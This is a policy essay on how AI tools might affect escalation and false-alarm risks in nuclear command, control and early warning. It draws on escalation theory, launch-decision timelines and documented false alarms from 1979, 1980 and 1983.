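# Escalation and irreversibility risks of AI in nuclear command, control and surveillance

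## How nuclear command and surveillance work and where AI fits in

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use, and send or withhold orders. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). NC3 draws on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the wider effort to collect and analyse information about an adversary's forces and activity. Both have used computers for decades. Newer software can learn from data and, more recently, write, summarise and plan, so it could take over work that officers and analysts used to do.

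Nuclear doctrine developed around a few dangers: false warnings, misread intentions, two sides reacting to each other's reactions, and launch orders that nobody can undo. Artificial intelligence (AI) may leave these dangers unchanged, increase them, reduce them or add new ones, depending on where in the system it is used and what it does there. Most of the examples are American because far more is public about the American system than about any other.

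### From a sensor to a launch

A Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (2019) estimated what would happen in each of those minutes.

About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite picks up the hot exhaust plume and transmits the data to warning teams at several command centres. The teams have to work out whether the plume belongs to a missile and, if so, whether it threatens North America. By minute four, the teams at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace command, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, must rate their confidence that the threat is real as none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, then between minutes four and nine officers notify the president and connect whichever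 advisers they can reach. STRATCOM's commander then takes about a minute to brief the president on the threat and the possible responses. Between minutes ten and fifteen, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and computers update the predicted targets. The president has until roughly minute seventeen to deliberate.

To order a strike, the president names an option to the Pentagon's war room and proves his or her identity with a code, which takes half a minute. The war room formats and transmits the order by minute twenty. The order is half the length of a tweet and contains the option, launch time, unlock codes and authentication codes. Missile crews check the authentication codes against their own. They then target and unlock the missiles and send the launch signal by minute twenty-two. The ICBMs leave their silos over the next five minutes, just before the first Russian warheads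 explode.

American procedure requires "dual phenomenology", meaning agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. In Blair's sequence, the radar check comes only after the president has heard the options.

Estimates of the president's share of the half-hour vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces reports analysts' estimate of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best, but counts only the time for weighing options. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing that may last thirty seconds. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive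 in fifteen minutes, before the deliberation in the longer timeline had finished. Other states face similar time limits. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China, as Andrew Erickson (2025) summarises it, Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM in about ninety seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes.

This speed is needed for one option, launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive. The argument for it is that submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can move with enough notice, but missiles in silos can escape an attack only by being fired. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, already leaned towards firing on warning in 1968, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). The option entered US war plans under Presidents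 Carter and Reagan.

Experts disagree about how much pressure the option to launch under attack puts on a president. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the president is not obliged to use it. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that a launch is a possible outcome of the process but never its default, and that the pressure would be high only in a massive attack on US nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed. Blair thought this view missed how the procedure works in practice. He described commanders "jamming" the president towards a quick yes, and cited General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said the military had built a system that pushed presidents towards launching under attack. The two accounts are compatible, because a president may be free not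 to launch even if the people on the call expect a launch. Blair's thin evidence consists of a retired general's testimony and accounts of exercises. The official account rests largely on interviews with insiders, and nobody has observed the process during a real attack.

Chambers and colleagues consider the most likely case to be a regional war in which an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon. The president would then have hours or a few days to decide, and new information would keep changing the options, which would in turn raise new questions. Software that helps analysts and planners would therefore have far more opportunity to influence the outcome than in the thirty-minute drill.

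### Always and never

NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which came out of a workshop of thirty specialists, calls this mission "Always/Never". Some measures serve both goals. For example, a submarine that an enemy cannot find can still retaliate later, so leaders don't need to rush a launch decision. Many other measures help one goal at the expense of the other.

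A warning system has to pick out missile launches from a background of aurora, solar glare and interference. If operators set it to react to fainter signals, it will miss fewer launches but report more things that are not launches. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM manual, possibly since replaced, which states that the rate of false reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero. The manual also shows that the military uses different settings for different purposes, even though the same satellites supply the data. It requires unambiguous warning of an attack on North America. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, which arrive quickly, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warning.

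Hayes also describes a small safeguard in the system for troops abroad. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, so that a slip of the hand does not send one. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action, which saves seconds but removes the safeguard when an error would do the most harm.

The same tension affects who may give the order. Giving the president sole authority keeps generals from starting a nuclear war, but an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one person. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan addressed this by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, which made retaliation more certain but weakened civilian control. Blair reports that the government rolled back the practice at the end of the Cold War.

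Chambers and colleagues describe two ways the process can fail. A president might act on a false warning or a misunderstanding, or the process might leave a president too unsure to act in the time available, when acting would have prevented further strikes. People who worry about nuclear accidents tend to discuss only the first failure, but military planners have to answer for both. An AI tool that promises faster warning is aimed at the second, the "always" side of the problem, though it may have other effects.

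### What nobody can take back

No one can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and the decision to launch becomes irreversible slightly earlier. According to Lewis, a new president learns that the order goes out within minutes and cannot be countermanded afterwards, even if the alarm was false. Blair judged that if a STRATCOM commander tried to stop a launch with a termination order, it would almost certainly arrive too late. Bombers are the exception because they take about eight hours to reach their targets, which leaves time to recall them before they release their weapons.

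Every step before a launch order is reversible in principle. The manual that Hayes studied requires a warning unit that sends a false report to cancel it at once. Officers can close a conference when the alarm turns out to be false, and have done so in every past American case. A commander can take forces off alert, an analyst can revise an assessment, and a president can ignore a recommendation.

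A mistaken assessment does no lasting damage if someone catches it well before the deadline for a launch decision, in minute six for example, but a correction in minute twenty-one is too late to prevent serious damage. Nearly all the proposed uses of AI are in steps that can be reversed before that deadline, which counts in their favour. Their safety depends on whether a person has the time, information and inclination to catch a mistake before the order goes out.

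### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" to describe programs that have little in common. Rule-based automation follows instructions written by a programmer, for instance to raise an alert when a heat signature passes a set level and the object follows a ballistic path. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rules to find out why. Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems that are transparent in this way.

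In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. No one writes the rules the program follows, and often no one can say afterwards what they are. Such programs can find patterns too complicated to write down, but they can also fail in ways their designers did not foresee, particularly when conditions differ from those in the training data.

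A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on text to produce more text, using machine learning on a very large scale. A program that classifies heat signatures has one narrow job, but a language model will produce an answer to nearly any question, including what an adversary intends and which response looks best.

Loose use of the word "AI" explains an apparent contradiction among experts. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop agreed that AI was already in use in early warning and signal processing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. Much of what the workshop participants called AI was rule-based. Some cases are borderline, such as NORAD's Pathfinder, a tool that fuses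 data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner count it as machine learning in support of nuclear warning, and that seems right.

Maintenance is the easiest part of the chain in which to start using AI. Machine-learning programs can use records of past failures to predict which part will fail. The records are plentiful, a technician can check the prediction, and nobody has to act within minutes. The workshop's participants largely agreed that this use carried little risk and might make the weapons safer.

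Early warning already relies on rule-based software that merges sensor feeds, raises alerts at preset thresholds and calculates where each missile will land, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. They expect machine learning to combine the feeds faster, tell warheads from decoys and cut false alarms. Writing about Chinese interest in the same idea, the Jamestown Foundation cautions that fusing the sensors may undermine dual phenomenology, a check that depends on separate infrared and radar readings. If one program combines those readings into a single result, the officer may no longer see that they conflict.

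The workshop saw higher risk in decision support, meaning software that summarises information, assesses a situation or proposes options to a human who decides. Existing tools present prepared options and their consequences. Saltini and colleagues foresee tools that recommend courses of action within moments and reorder target lists as intelligence comes in. Unlike software that predicts bearing failures, which can learn from thousands of bearings, software that predicts how a rival leader will respond to a limited nuclear strike has no past cases to learn from.

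Software already composes the launch message once a human has decided to launch, and AI might help route that message through a damaged network.

It is harder to say where language models fit, because they can affect nuclear decisions from outside NC3. Public reporting in 2025 left it unclear whether any were inside it. Shanahan is concerned about analysts' everyday use of these models. An analyst could use one to summarise intelligence for some ordinary purpose, and the summary could then go into a broader assessment that reaches the people preparing nuclear options, who may not know that a model was involved. A rule that governs only launch authority would not cover this. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any such use.

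### Kinds of escalation, and what it means to inherit a risk

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and strategists sort it by cause. It is deliberate when a state intensifies or widens the conflict on purpose and expects the other side to see it that way. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but doesn't expect the act to look escalatory. It is accidental when it results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act.

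Inadvertent escalation can result from shared hardware. Saltini and colleagues note that most NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, an overlap known as entanglement. A state that blinds a satellite to protect its troops from conventional missiles may also cut off its opponent's warning of a nuclear attack, and the opponent has to guess which was the aim. AI could contribute to any of the three kinds of escalation. If an AI system's false detection led to a launch, the escalation would be accidental, even though the president meant to give the order. A targeting program that lists an entangled radar as a routine conventional target could cause inadvertent escalation. A leader who trusts a program's forecast that the enemy will back down might escalate deliberately.

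To say that AI "inherits" a nuclear risk is to make a claim about one of these paths, where AI may affect the risk in several ways. The risk may stay the same, as with the trade-off between missed launches and false reports, which a learned detector faces just as a rule-based one does. It may shrink if better sensor fusion gives leaders an earlier and clearer picture. It may grow if, as the workshop's participants described, faster analysis encourages leaders to decide sooner, so that a tool meant to lengthen decision time shortens it. Or the risk may be new, as when an adversary corrupts the data from which a program learns, which has no close equivalent in a system of written rules.

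Each of these verdicts needs a baseline, which should usually be the present system, with its ageing computers and hurried officers, or another way of improving it, rather than a flawless human. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing every AI proposal with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology that might achieve as much with less risk. Chambers and colleagues prioritise three improvements: better-prepared advisers, forces and communications that are harder to destroy, and better warning and post-strike assessment. Of these, only warning and assessment are an obvious use for machine learning.

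## What escalation theory says about warning, ambiguity and feedback

Strategists worked out most of the theory of nuclear warning and escalation between the late 1950s and the early 1980s. It deals with people who are short of time and unsure what an opponent is about to do. AI could change how much time those people have, what they believe, or how exposed their weapons are.

### Forces that cannot survive a first strike

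Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that two nuclear-armed states would not deter each other automatically, contrary to what many people thought in the 1950s. A state deters attack by being able to strike back afterward, which is now called a second-strike capability, and it can own many weapons without having this ability. One commentator had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving an attack by that enemy at about one in a million, even if the ten stood at separate sites in very strong shelters.

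If both sides' forces are that exposed, he wrote, they are like two gunmen in a Western. Only the one who shoots first has a reasonable hope of surviving, so holding back is very risky for both. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, neither gains much by hurrying. Strategists call this second condition strategic stability, meaning that no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis.

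Wohlstetter saw that protecting nuclear forces through higher alert, dispersal and mobility makes a surprise attack less attractive but also makes an accident or an unauthorised act somewhat more likely. He still favoured protection, partly because a state that is sure it can retaliate can put effort into preventing accidents.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) makes the argument more generally. States that a surprise attack cannot destroy "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace." After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island and could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had shown what it wanted, but Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not. Jervis added that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the real one. An AI program meant to track mobile launchers or submarines could therefore do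 harm even if it would fail in a war, as long as the opponent believes it might work.

### When launching looks better than waiting

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how vulnerability affects a launch decision. Let p be the probability that a reported attack is real. Let L be the loss from waiting if the attack is real, and F the loss from launching if the report is false. L covers only what the country loses because its missiles were still in their silos, not the damage that the attack does whether or not the country launches.

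A leader's expected loss is (1 − p)F from launching and pL from waiting. Launching is better only if pL is larger than (1 − p)F, that is, if p exceeds F/(F + L). Thomas Schelling, an economist and leading nuclear strategist, gave the same condition as odds in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

| Loss from launching on a false alarm (F) | Loss from waiting when the attack is real (L) | Launch only if p exceeds |
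|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |

As L shrinks, the threshold approaches 100 per cent. A country with most of its warheads on submarines at sea has a small L, and in the last row a leader who is 98 per cent sure of an attack should still wait. A threshold below 50 per cent would require L to be larger than F, which is hard to believe when F is the harm from starting a nuclear war with a country that had not attacked.

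This formula compares launching now with not launching in time, but the leader can often wait a few minutes for another report. Suppose a radar reading will show for certain whether the attack is real, and the leader could still launch afterwards. If the attack is real, waiting adds a loss of c, because a few missiles might be hit before they are launched. With F and L at 100, c at 5 and p at 70 per cent, the expected loss is 30 for launching now, 70 for never launching and 3.5 for waiting. Under the first formula, the leader should launch, since 70 per cent is above the threshold of 50. When the leader can wait for the radar report, the threshold for launching before it arrives is F/(F + c), or about 95 per cent.

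Real reports are less conclusive than this one and so less useful, and a report that arrives after the last moment to launch is no use to this decision. But waiting has an advantage because nobody can undo a launch. If missiles could be recalled reliably, a leader could fire them at once and call them back when radar showed no incoming missiles.

Wohlstetter described the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a serious but uncertain warning and turned back unless ordered to continue. If crews had instead flown on unless recalled, a false alarm and one broken radio could have led a single bomber to start the war. With hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms, he thought, this would sooner or later become almost certain. Because missiles had no dependable recall, he expected leaders to demand much clearer evidence before firing them, to take longer to decide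 and to be less likely to fire at all. American planners nevertheless later adopted launch on warning for missiles.

AI could affect every term in this calculation. It could change L if surveillance made a country doubt that its submarines or mobile missiles would survive, and it could lower c by speeding up the next report. Its most direct effect would be on p. A program may give a detection a probability of 97 per cent, but that is a good estimate of p only if the situation resembles the program's training data. Marion Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that there is very little data from nuclear crises. An officer who can see why a rule-based alarm went off can correct for something the rule ignores, such as a satellite that has malfunctioned all week, but this is much harder when an opaque program gives only a number.

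Shared errors also distort p. Suppose the satellite and the radar each mistake 1 per cent of some harmless kind of event for a missile. If the mistakes are independent, both sensors will be wrong together once in ten thousand such events. If one program interprets both sets of data and a single fault in it causes both mistakes, they could be wrong together once in a hundred. A leader who takes their agreement as independent confirmation would then be far too confident in the warning.

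### How fear feeds on itself

The discussion so far has assumed an opponent who does not react. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, considered what happens when each side is also watching the other. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot, and so on.

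Schelling tried and failed to derive mathematically the seemingly obvious result that two sides' suspicions would build on each other until somebody fired. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking irrationally, through madness or a mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. If each side had a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both still did best by holding back, which was worth 0.64 against 0.4 for attacking. At 80 per cent, both did better by attacking. The likelihood of war didn't rise gradually, but either stayed at the level set by those original chances or jumped to certainty.

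Schelling derived the spiral in two other ways. In the first, he assumed that people get nervous, so fear makes each person more likely to shoot without deciding to. In the second, he gave two calculating leaders imperfect warning systems. A leader who grows more afraid of an attack will accept weaker evidence of one, which makes a launch on a false alarm more likely. That puts the opponent in more danger and gives him reason to do the same. Schelling called such a warning system the mechanical counterpart of nervousness in front of a burglar. The spiral settles down only if the strengths of the two sides' responses to each other multiply to less than one.

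In a simplified model of this feedback, an incident raises country A's alert by one unit. Country B raises its own alert by a fraction b of any rise in A's, and A responds to any rise in B's by a fraction a. A's alert therefore rises by 1, then by a further ab, then by (ab)², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − ab). If a and b are both 0.5, the total rise is about 1.3 times the original shock. At 0.8 it is 2.8 times, at 0.9 it is 5.3 and at 0.95 it is 10.3. The same incident therefore raises A's alert nearly four times as much when both countries respond at 0.95 as when both respond at 0.8, although the first pair may look only slightly jumpier. If ab is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, although in reality forces would reach full alert or someone would open fire.

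Faster software can make this process reach its end point sooner, even if the end point stays the same. At 0.95, four rounds of response bring A to about 4.1, compared with an eventual maximum of 10.3. If each round takes a day, the two governments have four days to telephone each other before A reaches 4.1. If automated analysis cuts each round to an hour, A almost reaches its maximum within two days.

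Software may also change how strongly each side responds. A program tuned never to miss an attack would probably recommend a stronger response to an opponent's alert, which raises a. A program that correctly recognised the opponent's moves as defensive would lower it. If officers on A's side pause and decide to leave their forces as they are, a is zero and A's alert stays at one unit. Shared errors are a danger between countries too. If the same odd event in space misled similar software in both, each side would start with its own shock, and with both responses at 0.8, each would end at 5 units instead of 2.8.

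Schelling warned that better detection does not necessarily make both sides safer. Leaders choose how sensitive to make a warning system, and some technical improvements change the trade-off so that they choose a setting with more false alarms than before. Both sides would often be better off if they agreed to be less quick to attack, but neither could verify the other's compliance, which depends largely on how long a leader will wait to be sure. Neither side could verify a threshold set in the other's software either. Schelling also suggested that a rich country might benefit from paying to improve its opponent's warning system.

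The security dilemma that Jervis described is a slower form of this feedback, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, trade or colonies. A government might likewise buy AI surveillance because it fears a surprise attack, while its opponent sees a way to locate its missiles for attack. Wohlstetter had already remarked that aerial reconnaissance could not show what the men at a missile base intended, and better image recognition doesn't remove that difficulty.

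There is a respectable case against worrying mainly about spirals. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis contrasted the spiral view with the deterrence view, which holds that war comes from weakness. Threats and insecurity may have produced the war of 1914, but conciliation produced the one that began in 1939. Someone who has 1939 in mind will want an opponent to be certain of retaliation and will welcome AI that makes retaliation quicker and surer. Schelling thought that the risk of events getting out of control restrained aggressors, because a state that starts a crisis cannot be confident of how it will end. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If he was right, making crises perfectly safe could encourage more of them. Reducing risk may therefore have drawbacks, but that is a poor reason to add software errors to a system that already involves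 plenty of chance.

### Conventional wars that reach nuclear forces

Escalation requires somebody to believe that an important line has been crossed. *Preventing the Unthinkable* (Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 2022) uses a definition in which the line has to matter to only one participant, so the other may not know it exists.

Barry Posen, another political scientist, applied this kind of reasoning to conventional war. He warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". His later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), treats pressure towards nuclear escalation as a natural part of fighting on land, at sea or in the air, even when nothing malfunctions and nobody wants a nuclear war. For example, a navy that hunts enemy submarines to protect its convoys may also sink some that carry nuclear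 missiles, leaving the enemy with fewer to retaliate with.

The physicist James Acton applied the argument to entangled command systems, where the victim of a conventional attack may mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. Losing a warning satellite is especially dangerous because it strengthens the case for launching in two ways. It raises the victim's estimate of p, since a nuclear attacker would also want to destroy the satellite, and it removes one of the reports that would have been worth waiting for.

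AI can enter this process without any direct connection to a nuclear weapon. *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) made this argument about AI and nuclear risk in general. A planner with an afternoon to check a program's list of targets might notice an entangled radar on it, but one who has to approve hundreds of targets an hour probably would not.

The speed of conventional war is also a danger in itself. Michael Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon until 2024, explains why in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Leaders might fear that they would lose a war fought at machine speed, or be killed, before they could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They could respond by adopting launch on warning or by authorising commanders in advance to use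 nuclear weapons. Horowitz also gives the objection that nuclear war plans have always assumed a conventional war might go badly and quickly, and that even a rapid defeat need not remove a country's ability to retaliate. He concedes that this objection is weaker where nuclear and conventional command systems are mixed.

### More time or less

People who disagree about AI in early warning often base their arguments on the same fact, that software is fast. Messmer thinks a program that recognised an attack sooner could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Horowitz offers a psychological reason to value that time. People in a hurry fall back on intuitive judgement, but with more time they can reason deliberately, which might be enough to expose a false warning.

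In Blair's timeline of an American launch decision, about three minutes pass between a satellite first detecting a missile and the warning teams giving their assessment, so even instant and perfect classification could save no more than three minutes. The extra time would help a president, but much of the delay comes later, in steps such as reaching advisers by phone, and software that recognises missile plumes would not shorten those steps.

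In the launch calculation, earlier detection lowers c, the loss from waiting for another report, and so makes it easier to hold back. This helps only if the leader uses the extra minutes to wait instead of deciding sooner. An early report that turns out to be wrong can also use up more time than it saved.

The argument that AI will leave leaders less time to decide is mostly about its use on the battlefield. Armed forces want AI so that they can act before an opponent can react, and their opponents want it for the same reason. Even an excellent warning program would not relieve that pressure. AI could quite possibly give a president three extra minutes in the thirty-minute missile scenario while cutting days of deliberation to hours in a regional war. If Chambers and colleagues are right that a nuclear decision is more likely to arise in a regional war, the lost days should matter more to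 planners than the extra minutes.

### Which states will take risks with AI

Horowitz thinks both camps may be right, about different states and at different times. His theory begins with second-strike confidence. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from AI that is fast but unreliable, so it should leave early warning and launch procedures largely as they are. A state that fears losing its forces or leaders in a first strike has more reason to accept the risk of using it. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be tempted. He attributes Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed craft to Russia's sense of conventional inferiority to the United States, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons.

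The type of government may matter as well. An autocrat might worry that soldiers would refuse an order to use nuclear weapons, and an algorithm would reduce the number of people able to refuse. Horowitz recognises that leaders who like to keep control may not want to hand any of it to a machine, but he expects distrust of the soldiers to outweigh that reluctance in the long run.

The other half of the theory is about trust. Early on, people tend to think that a new technology works better than it does. They rely on it too much and stop looking for its errors, a tendency known as automation bias. Accidents and disappointments then lower their trust while the technology keeps improving, which produces a "trust gap". Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading ones were available. With experience, people's expectations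 come to match what the technology can do, which Horowitz calls calibration.

He considers the stage of excessive trust the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because a military might then give a warning program more authority than it deserves. Too little trust can also do harm, because officers who ignored a program that could expose false alarms would fail to recognize some of them. He allows that slightly too much suspicion might be a useful safeguard in missile warning, even if it looks inefficient.

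The first half of the theory explains a good deal, but it fits the United States imperfectly. The country has long had submarines that are very hard to find, so by this reasoning it should have felt little need for hurried launch procedures. It kept the option of launch on warning anyway, for the sake of its missiles in silos. Planners can evidently be confident in the force as a whole and still worry about its weakest part. Confidence is also hard to measure, because outsiders can see what a state builds but can only guess how confident its leaders feel. An analyst could easily infer low confidence from risky behaviour and then use it to explain that same behaviour.

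If the theory is right, a stronger state that uses AI to track an opponent's missiles would make a mistaken launch against itself more likely. The tracking lowers the opponent's confidence in its second strike, which gives the opponent more reason to automate its own warning and response. This is another case of the security dilemma, and the stronger state is best able to prevent it but also feels least threatened.

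The account of trust has a different weakness. People calibrate their trust by seeing a tool succeed and fail many times, but a nuclear warning system has never had to detect a real large-scale attack. Its operators can learn how often it raises false alarms, but they can estimate how often it would miss an attack only through simulations that rest on the same assumptions as the system. If engineers replace the program every few years, some of the experience with the old version no longer applies. Operators may therefore take much longer to calibrate their trust in these systems than people did with rifles.

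Horowitz reasons that fast progress in AI could shorten the period in which militaries use unreliable programs, but could also make AI surveillance a more serious threat to hidden forces. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that it would take about forty-five years to build a machine that could do mathematical research. Machines already do it, so his arguments about fast progress deserve more weight than they would have if those forecasts had been right.

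### The missing numbers

Horowitz says there isn't enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. The older theories also had little evidence. Jervis noted that the First World War seemed the obvious example of a war caused by fear of being attacked first, but that historians dispute whether that fear caused it. Nobody has measured a and b in a real confrontation between nuclear powers or knows how a president would weigh F against L with a few minutes left to decide.

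We also can't infer much about the size of the risk from the absence of nuclear war. Schelling compared a government that survives a dangerous crisis to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette, since neither has learned that the risk is safe to take.

Without these quantities, theory often cannot show whether an AI tool would help or harm. For example, a warning centre might get ten false alarms a year and pass one in ten up to national leaders. If a new AI program cut the false alarms to five, but officers trusted it more and passed on two in five, leaders would receive twice as many false alarms as before. If officers still passed on only one in ten, leaders would receive half as many as before.

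## What past false alarms and automated systems show

Theory doesn't settle how large these risks are, but a few past false alarms are documented well enough to trace from the first bad signal to the moment someone called them off. None of the systems involved used machine learning, but they combined sensors, computers and officers working under time pressure, and an AI warning program would be added to the same kind of arrangement.

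Warning officers resolve most false signals before senior leaders are involved. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate investigation, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences that American warning officers held between January 1979 and June 1980 about stray heat signatures or changes to the sensors. Officers held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only four times. They had never called a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

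### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers in Colorado with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data appeared on the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and that explanation persisted. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, and he wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

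Screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and in the Pentagon showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Officers started the alert procedures and called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

Data straight from the sensors stopped the alarm, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some of this data as well as NORAD's processed version, and within a minute officers there saw that the two didn't match. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The conference declared the alarm false in under six minutes. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. This contradicts later accounts such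 as Kimball (2019), which says American bombers and missiles were on full alert that day.

### June 1980: a line check that looked like an attack

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that its lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

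At 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and sent its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. After that, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were getting different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference so that everyone would know there was no attack. But under standing procedure, that conference also sent the Pacific Command's airborne command post towards the runway, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

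Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It succeeded, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

A famous story is probably about this alarm. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to wake the president over a report of 2,200 missiles when he learned in a third call that the report was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, given the hour of the call and the fault that turned zeros into twos.

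Investigators disagreed about how serious the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to unleashing a nuclear war. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 the GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements concern different risks, since a bomber crew starting its engines is many steps from dropping a bomb, but an opponent may notice. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, starting a chain reaction. An official could say only that he hoped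 the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### September 1983 and January 1995: when the sensor is wrong

In both of those American cases, the sensors were right and the error came from a computer behind them. In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the error began in a satellite. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds registered as the flame of a missile leaving an American silo. The computer reported one launch and then four more. According to RFE/RL, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had orders to pass a warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm instead.

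Physics Today gives the reasons he later offered. An American first strike would have used far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the satellites, and ground radar, which should have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

The Soviet Union had only recently gained those minutes. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which reviews American intelligence for the president, estimated in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that the satellites and two new long-range radars had raised Soviet warning of an ICBM attack from about thirteen minutes to about thirty. A leader who waited for the older radars to confirm a satellite warning before believing it would again have had only about thirteen minutes.

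Petrov's report could not have launched anything by itself, so he may have prevented a very dangerous half-hour rather than, as people often say, a nuclear war. PFIAB thought that no more than three political leaders could authorise a launch, and they too might have waited for the radars. The evidence is also thinner than the number of retellings suggests, because nearly all of it comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. A typical newspaper version, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), relies on a 1999 *Washington Post* report.

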